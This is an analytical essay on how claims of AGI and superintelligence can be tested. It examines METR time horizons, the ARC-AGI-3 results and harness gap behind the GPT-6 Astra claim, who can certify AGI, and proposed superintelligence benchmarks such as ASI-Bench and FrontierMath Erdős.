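People sometimes use METR's time horizon as evidence that AI can work over long periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the results:

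$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete the task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use.

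The main difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) described in January, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, lies near or beyond the longest ones, and METR has to estimate it from the slope of the curve, $\beta$. For example, if a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is about 8 hours when $\beta$ is 0.8, but more than 17 hours when $\beta$ is 0.4.

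Errors in the human times make this worse. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them could shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though plausible reductions ranged from zero to 60%. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

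METR updated its tests in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

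A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to all work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do.

Even a perfectly accurate horizon would only partly test continuity. To complete a long task, a system must follow a plan, keep track of what it has done and correct its mistakes, but it can do all this in one session and then forget everything. A person who did the same twelve-hour job eight times would probably be much better at it by the end. METR's test uses eight attempts to measure how reliably a model succeeds, and the result doesn't depend on whether the eighth is better than the first. A model could therefore have a twelve-hour horizon without learning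 anything between tasks.

### Objections to requiring continuity

Tests that last for days cost more than written exams, though the computing cost is modest. Running all of *Continual Learning Exam* with feedback cost about $721 for Claude Opus 5, and one cheaper model completed it for $16. Experts' time is likely to be the larger expense, since they must write connected tasks and check that people could learn from them. Comparing the results with people's also requires volunteers who will come back several days later. An AI agent doesn't need a real week if nothing in it changes while it is idle, so an examiner can fit the week's unrelated work into a few hours. The total cost is reasonable for testing a claim as important as AGI, but too high for testing every minor update.

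Another objection is that memory may be a product feature. A company can switch it on for paying customers and off for everyone else, and it seems odd that changing a setting could make a model more intelligent. The harness does have a large effect on scores. *Continual Learning Exam* tested six models in two harnesses, and the average score with feedback was 28.2% in one and 16.8% in the other. Burnell and colleagues accept this oddity and prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use.

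They are right to do so, provided the examiner names the harness and settings along with the model. A claim that a system is AGI should apply only to the version that passed. The experiments also show that a system needs more than a place to store notes. GPT-5.4 gained much less from its notes than from the full conversation, which suggests that choosing what to write down and using it later are separate abilities.

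The continuity requirement is much older than models' good exam results, since Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition already included learning after creation. Critics who complain of moving goalposts have a more convincing case about the pass mark, because neither of the two large experiments set a score that would count as human-level continuity, and their main results include no people for comparison. The examiner should therefore test people first and publish the required levels of retention, transfer and preservation of old skills before testing the system.

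## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The main evidence was the model's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported near the top of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

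### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third edition of Chollet's ARC puzzles, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of turn-based games that the player has never seen before. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what each action does, how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

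ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the human baseline was set. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Participants attempted about nine games per session. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level.

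Suppose ten people try a level and six of them finish it, in 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 actions. The baseline is 45 actions. It leaves out the four people who got stuck, so it is somewhat tougher than a typical participant's performance.

An AI that needs 90 actions to complete this level is less efficient than the baseline. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a player needed to understand the game. This applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. If the test rewarded only completion, a system that stumbled on the solution after thousands of moves would score as well as one that worked it out in 40.

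The action count leaves out the thinking a system does between actions, which can be expensive. ARC Prize's cheapest run with Astra cost $17,332, enough to pay people to attempt more than 1,300 games.

### Astra's scores in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private set of games, using two harnesses and six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

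| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model and the games were the same in both columns, but the harnesses differed in what they kept between requests during a game.

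With the Standard harness, Astra gets all the information it needs to solve the game and can write notes, which it keeps until the game ends. It decides what to put in them. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, what they were carrying and which way they were facing. Others recorded rules and unfinished plans. Any reasoning that Astra leaves out of its notes is lost by the next request.

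The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to the examiner. When the conversation gets long, the software replaces it with a shorter version so that the model can still use its earlier work.

It is therefore wrong to describe the Standard harness as a test without memory. Such a test would also have to delete the notes, and ARC Prize reports no such run. The Next Web (2026) inaccurately calls the Adapter OpenAI's own harness. Both harnesses are part of ARC Prize's testing policy, and the Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context.

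Most news reports compare two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, that come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. With the Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters, since all six scores lie within about 3 points of one another. With the Standard harness, it matters a great deal, but more effort does not always help. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

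Astra's most striking result compared with people also comes from the Adapter. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more even when it succeeded. That prediction was wrong for Astra, at least in these games.

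Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the announcement gave the score as 98.6%, and that the published page gave 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results suggest a simpler explanation for this change, because 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI did publish the best of six results, but this added only 1.3 points, far less than the choice of harness added.

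### What the gap shows about memory

At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% when it had to rely on its notes and 98% when it also kept its hidden reasoning and the compacted conversation. This gap is good evidence that continuity within a game matters. Astra evidently worked out a lot that it did not write down in a usable form. Similarly, on Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 gained less from its own notes than from the whole conversation.

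On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. One plausible reason is that with the Standard harness it had to keep working out the same things. That might also explain why the Standard runs cost more at lower effort, since a player that doesn't understand the game makes more moves and every move costs money. The most expensive Standard run, with no reasoning effort, cost $49,791, compared with $26,098 at maximum effort.

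The Adapter both preserves hidden reasoning and compacts the conversation, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. To separate their effects, ARC Prize would need one run with only the preserved reasoning and another with only the compaction.

These results don't show whether Astra can learn over weeks. Its notes last only until the end of the game, and the test doesn't require it to apply lessons from one game to another. As Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* puts it, "the learning dies with the run". A system could score 100% with either harness and still have to rediscover every rule the next day.

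An examiner could test whether Astra retains what it learns by having it replay the same games several days later, in a new session, and comparing it with a copy playing them for the first time. If the experienced copy needed fewer actions, it had retained some of what it learned. Burnell and colleagues consider such retention necessary for robust behaviour.

### Testing the model or the whole system

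People who treat 62.7% as Astra's real score usually want to judge the model, while those who prefer 99.9% usually want to judge the system that people will use, including the software around the model.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system. Developers often don't disclose how a system works, and an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the other parts. Even if an examiner could isolate the model, the result would be a poor guide to how the whole product performs. They add that the human brain also has distinct systems that work together, and tests of a person's reasoning don't exclude their memory.

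They admit that better software would then make the same model more intelligent, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

The calculator comparison fits some additions to a model better than others. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. People in the human sample had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Preserving the model's own reasoning is different, because a person playing the game remembers why they made the last move without any equipment. In this respect, the Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

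ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. ARC Prize also needs common conditions to compare models from different companies, because each company manages context differently. Live Science reports that many researchers object to the Adapter because rival developers can't use it. This is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against another model's Standard score. The organization now plans to publish both kinds of result, with labels, on its leaderboard.

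The Adapter score seems more relevant to the claim that AGI has arrived, provided that OpenAI's customers get the same features. The claim is about what a system can do, so it would be odd to reject it because the system fails when an examiner discards its reasoning. But the Adapter score supports the claim only for Astra with those features, not for Astra in every program a customer might build around it.

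### Who said AGI had arrived

Brockman's claim was less definite than the headlines. He said that people might look back and decide AGI was created around this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when journalists pressed him. OpenAI does not describe Astra as AGI on its launch page.

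Brockman had given a more useful criterion before Astra's release. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, still jagged in its abilities but able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. An examiner could turn this into a test by sampling such tasks and setting a pass mark, but he didn't set one.

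According to Information Age, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Huang had already announced AGI once. Fortune (2026) reported that in March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, pointing out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In August he dismissed the milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had changed his definition. He didn't define AGI in his September post, but he did mention that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, asked whether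 Huang had a financial incentive, as Fortune (2026) reported that month. He did, but that alone doesn't make the claim false.

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had favoured for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had similarly complained in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has been reached confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

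Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that, after Huang's post, Marcus estimated that Astra might complete one or two of the ten tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. They had suggested that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But a system that completes two might still be AGI by a less demanding definition, because passing a test can be sufficient for AGI without being necessary. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the ten seem closer to tests of superintelligence. Marcus also argues, according to Expansión, that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI.

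Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said ARC-AGI-3 covers only the ability to deal with new problems efficiently, and he doubts that any single test could cover general intelligence. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His challenge is useful because people can test it. If they looked for such tasks and found none, he would have to change his mind.

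Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI either. She argues that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good argument against concluding that Astra has not achieved AGI, since on her account the question has no answer until somebody settles the definition.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results "meaningful progress" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the scores. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a lot of human work has neither. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web.

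Forrester gave the clearest "yes". In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, and it thinks Astra has reached the first, "competent" stage. It also thinks the critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

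Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria more than a year before applying them, but Astra's results fit them less well than Forrester's verdict suggests. Its general definition requires a system to work across domains, but stage one only requires it to work within one domain under close supervision, so Forrester gives the AGI label to systems that may not meet its own definition. Stage one also includes carrying out related tasks over days, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester cites the programs that Astra wrote during the games, alongside its 62.7% Standard score. Those programs came from PRO-LONG, where ARC Prize had given Astra a place to run code. They show that Astra can build tools, but they didn't contribute to the Standard score.

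### Astra under different definitions

The AGI Society, which has ties to a long-running conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. The review points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain.

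The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped formalize and verify it. The proof, even if correct, is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it.

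The table applies several definitions to Astra. AutomationBench tests business tasks that involve several steps and applications, Agents' Last Exam tests professional tasks in real software, and OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use. OpenAI reported the results for all three.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict or missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% in closed games | No claim of AGI; needs open-ended tasks |
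| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not established; needs evidence from many kinds of workplace |
| Brockman before Astra | Do almost any intellectual task on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Brockman says yes; needs a pass mark |
| Fridman's question to Huang, March 2026 | Start a company and build it up to $1 billion | None offered | Huang considered it met before Astra's release |
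| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No published set of marks | Needs the whole battery, including recall in a new session |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match people in ten cognitive faculties | No published profile | Needs private tasks and a human sample |
| Marcus and Brundage | Complete at least eight of ten set tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Not met |
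| Walsh | Match all human cognitive abilities | Strong results on some abilities | Walsh doubts it; needs a search for simple failures |
| Forrester, stage one | Work within one domain under close supervision, over days, and refine its own actions | Learning and tool-building in games | Forrester says yes; needs work lasting several days |

Only Brockman, Huang and Forrester answer yes. Forrester applied its own criteria, Huang accepted the criterion Fridman offered him, and Brockman did not say whether he was still using his earlier one. These verdicts are less informative than the absence of test results. Nobody seems to have published Astra's results on either of the two broad batteries designed to measure general intelligence, even though most of the tasks in the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues would take far less time than a long research project.

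The other results suggest that Astra would still have a jagged profile. It scored more than twice as high on AutomationBench as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 18.1%. Yet at launch both models scored 61 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. According to Live Science, Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its overall ability would have to explain why Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher on the general index, was not.

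### Applying the definitional criteria to Forrester's claim

Aguilera Briones's framework, published in June 2026, offers a more systematic way to examine such claims. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, and adds an audit of who wrote the definition and who can declare that a system has met it. It gives no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements that the ratings are supposed to reveal.

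The September claims by Brockman and Huang came without a definition, so there is nothing to rate. Forrester's claim can be examined properly because it has published criteria. These ratings apply the framework's rules to Forrester's first stage:

| Criterion | Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent judges agree on the result of a test? | Partial | It names observable behaviour but doesn't say how well a system must do |
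| Generality | Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow afterwards? | Low | One domain is enough, and the judge can choose it |
| Autonomy | Does it say how independently the system must act? | High | It allows close supervision and leaves independence to stage two |
| Reference standard | Does it state precisely what to compare the system with? | Low | "Effectively" is the only standard |
| Procedural stability | Will the same rule have the same meaning later? | Partial | Forrester published it in advance but decided afterwards what counts as barely passing |

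Another reader could reasonably change some of these ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether independent evaluators would agree. But the low rating for generality is the hardest to dispute, and low generality is a serious weakness in a definition of artificial general intelligence.

The audit has five parts: authorship, material interests, certification, outside verification or appeal, and the power to revise the definition. Forrester wrote its own definition and certified that Astra had met it. It sells advice about AI, and in the announcement it invites clients to book a session about what to do next. Only clients can read the full report that contains the criteria, so most outsiders can't check how Forrester applied them. Forrester mentions no way to appeal in the announcement, and it presumably decides on any revision. A government should therefore be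 reluctant to use the verdict as a public standard, though under the framework's rules these facts don't prove that the verdict is wrong or that Forrester had a bad motive.

Forrester could make the claim easier to judge by naming the domains, setting a success rate, stating which people the system has to match, and letting someone else run the test. Astra might well pass, and people who accepted the result would know more clearly what they were accepting than they do with "barely competent".

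### Who has the authority to certify AGI

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have changed the commercial rights of OpenAI and Microsoft. Aguilera Briones traces the history of their agreement from public reports and the companies' own statements. Under terms in force from 2019, OpenAI appears to have had the right to decide initially whether AGI had arrived, and it also had an interest in the answer.

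The two companies reportedly used a financial test as well. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to apply than "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product with enough customers could pass, while competition might keep prices too low for a much more general system to pass.

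In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models through the Azure cloud service, until AGI arrived. OpenAI would still declare that AGI had arrived, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. This was an improvement because OpenAI, which stood to gain from ending Microsoft's exclusive rights, could no longer settle the question alone. But the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and its members could have disagreed about memory or economic value, as Astra's critics do.

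In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents don't explain the change or say whether the panel still has any role. Aguilera Briones concludes only that the AGI trigger now matters less commercially, and warns against guessing at the companies' motives. So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, much less money depended on whether he was right, at least under this agreement. Walsh thinks the label is still valuable to OpenAI because it helps the company raise funds.

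OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when the definition became inconvenient. A government that copied a company's definition into law could not take part in such negotiations, and the company might later change what it meant by AGI. The government would do better to write its own criteria, appoint examiners with no stake in the result, and say in advance how a developer or a critic could appeal.

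## Setting a score for superintelligence

A score-based definition of AGI can take its pass mark from human results, but one for superintelligence needs a pass mark above all of them. At that level, an examiner soon runs out of people to compare the system with and of questions that any person can answer.

### The ceiling of a test with known answers

No system can score above 100%, so if the best people score close to that, the test can't measure how far a system exceeds them.

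A formula that test designers often use gives the chance that a candidate of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

Suppose an exam has 100 problems of difficulty 0, and three candidates take it.

| Candidate | Ability | Chance of a perfect score | Chance of solving a problem of difficulty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human expert | 5 | 51% | 2% |
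| System A | 6 | 78% | 5% |
| System B | 12 | 99.9% | 95% |

The expert, System A and System B could all easily score 100%. System A is only slightly better than the expert, while System B can solve nearly all of the problems that the other two can't. Adding more questions of the same difficulty would help only a little in telling them apart. On an exam with 10,000 such questions, System A would miss about 25 and System B probably none, but a few dozen mistakes in the answer key would hide that difference.

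Answer keys contain mistakes, even in carefully made tests. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems.

In about a year, AI models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it. The best model solved 6.3% in July 2025, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), and OpenAI reports 98% for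 GPT-6 Astra, or all but one of the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen.

Few mathematicians, if any, could solve nearly all of Tier 4, because the problems come from so many branches of the subject. But for each problem there was at least one person who knew the answer. Astra's score therefore suggests that it has a wider range than any individual mathematician, but doesn't show whether it is better than the specialists as a group.

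### Individuals, teams and humanity

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best human brains in practically every field. A stricter definition could compare it with the best teams, or with everything humanity can do by working together. If $h_{ik}$ is what person $i$ can do in field $k$, $T_k$ is what the best team can do and $C_k$ is what humanity can do, then

$$\max_i h_{ik} \le T_k \le C_k$$

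because a team can include the best individual, and humanity includes every team. This assumes that the groups are well organized and that everyone has the same time and equipment.

The choice matters a lot for a system whose abilities are uneven across fields. Suppose examiners can rate the hardest work anyone can do in each of ten fields from 0 to 100. In every field, the best individual scores 60, the best team 75 and humanity 90. The system scores 95 in three fields, 80 in four, 65 in two and 40 in one.

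| Rule | Against the best individuals | Against the best teams | Against humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in every field | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ahead in at least nine fields | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Higher average | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The system averages 77.5, just enough to beat the teams, although it trails them in three fields. Two people may agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

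Nobody has a good way of measuring humanity's combined effort. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, but a vote is a poor way to combine that many players. A definition that compares a system with humanity's combined effort has to specify how people may organize, how long they have and how much they can spend. It also has to specify how many copies of the system may run at once, since a million copies of a merely competent researcher could outproduce any university.

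A chess program on an ordinary laptop can beat every living player. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, compared with the roughly 200,000 that laboratories had worked out in half a century. It learned from those laboratory results, which remain more reliable than its predictions. Neither program qualifies as a superintelligence under any of these standards, because each works in a single narrow field. A system that scored 100 in one field and 0 in the other nine would average 10.

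### The Einstein Test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, January 2025) proposes testing whether an AI can repeat one of the great discoveries of the past when given only what people knew before it. For example, a system with data from before 1905 would have to produce special relativity or something formally equivalent.

The test would work as follows:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias towards a solution.
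2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen.
3. It supplies a dataset with nothing from after the discovery.
4. The developers train the system on that dataset, under supervision.
5. The system gets the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, in wording that doesn't suggest the answer.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiments the system asks for, provided that people could have done them at the time and at a reasonable cost.

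The system passes if its theory covers the original and fails if it keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude lucky discoveries such as penicillin, and they start with physics and mathematics, where it is easier to show that two theories are equivalent. They would be impressed by one success and think five or ten would be extraordinary.

This proposal is strong because the system can't have read the answer. Asking a current model to derive relativity wouldn't show whether it could discover the theory itself, because its training data contains thousands of explanations of it.

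The main difficulty is avoiding hints. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to write the questions, and don't want the system to know that an answer even exists. But choosing a question already known to have led to a revolution is itself a hint. The dataset's cut-off date is also a problem. Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity by 1904, so a dataset that ends just before Einstein's paper contains much of the mathematics. Ending it ten years earlier would leave out work that Einstein could build on.

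The test would also be expensive, since a new model would have to be trained from scratch on a different dataset for each discovery. Benrimoh and colleagues want limits on time and computing but don't say what they should be, and they report no trials. They accept that failing the test would not be conclusive. There was far less text in 1905 than there is now, so a method that produces a weak model from the old data might produce a superintelligence from today's.

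Success would not establish superintelligence either, because a system that repeats Einstein's work has only matched Einstein. Benrimoh and colleagues therefore call it a test of "candidacy" and suggest that systems that pass go on to unsolved problems. The standard would also vary with the discovery. Special relativity was mostly one person's achievement, while quantum mechanics, which they would also accept, took many people decades.

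### ASI-Bench

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *ASI-BENCH* and have tested models. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, has 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or about 500 hours per project.

Each project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and marking. In one project, the system gets data on how a pattern on a surface changes over time and must predict its later state. The first version supplies the equation and a step-by-step method for solving it. The second describes only the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gives only the data and the goal, so the system must find its own model. The fourth adds distractions, such as notes with wrong guesses and chatter about sport.

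A program checks that the output is valid and compares it with a reference result, using weighted criteria. The final score, out of 100, is the average over all the projects. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, nearly all of them three times.

| System | Full method | Method only named | Goal and data | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
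| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the systems' scores by 21.8 points on average, and removing the name of the method lowered them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a working procedure. That is plausible, but the marking may explain part of the drop. The full instructions specify the parameters, so a system that follows them is more likely to match the reference result closely. A system without them could lose marks for making different but sensible choices.

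The harness affected scores here too. The model MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 over the four versions in one harness and 23.3 in another. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. Claude Opus 5 cost about $2,728 per run and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort setting cost about $684, but they scored nearly the same when given only the goal and data.

Despite its name, ASI-Bench sets no pass mark for superintelligence. Zhou and colleagues give no human results either, so nobody knows whether 51.6 is better or worse than a good researcher would do in the same time. The systems took about 46 minutes per project on average when they had only the goal and the data, which is very quick for research. People set the goal of every project and had already obtained the reference result. A system that found a better model than the reference would gain nothing and might lose marks. A score of 100 would show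 that a system can do the kinds of research people have already done, in many fields and without being told how. That would be very useful, but it wouldn't show whether the system could go beyond the known answers.

### Tests made of unsolved problems

To get around the ceiling, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends asking questions that nobody can answer yet. It also recommends optimization tasks, such as making a program run faster, where a system can keep improving after it beats the best human result.

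FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). They come from the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom picked those he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

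The first problem on Erdős's list dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

The system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

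The four zeros are a floor effect. Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, but a test too hard for both models shows no difference between them.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, including the 1931 problem. Astra proved Erdős wrong by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as anyone likes if $n$ is large enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved problems by 29 October, many of them from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

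Each solution goes beyond what humanity had achieved on that problem, but that is a weaker result than beating humanity's combined effort. Perhaps a few dozen people had worked seriously on some of these problems, in between teaching and other research. Nobody knows what a thousand mathematicians would have found if a government had paid them to work on the list for a year.

### Difficulties with open problems

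Checking answers is hard even in mathematics, where it is easier than almost anywhere else. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model solved it in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A system might therefore solve a problem and get no credit because it couldn't finish translating its proof into Lean. In another collection, Epoch avoids Lean by asking for objects that a program can test, such as a particular graph, but it had to drop two problems because the programs might have missed correct solutions.

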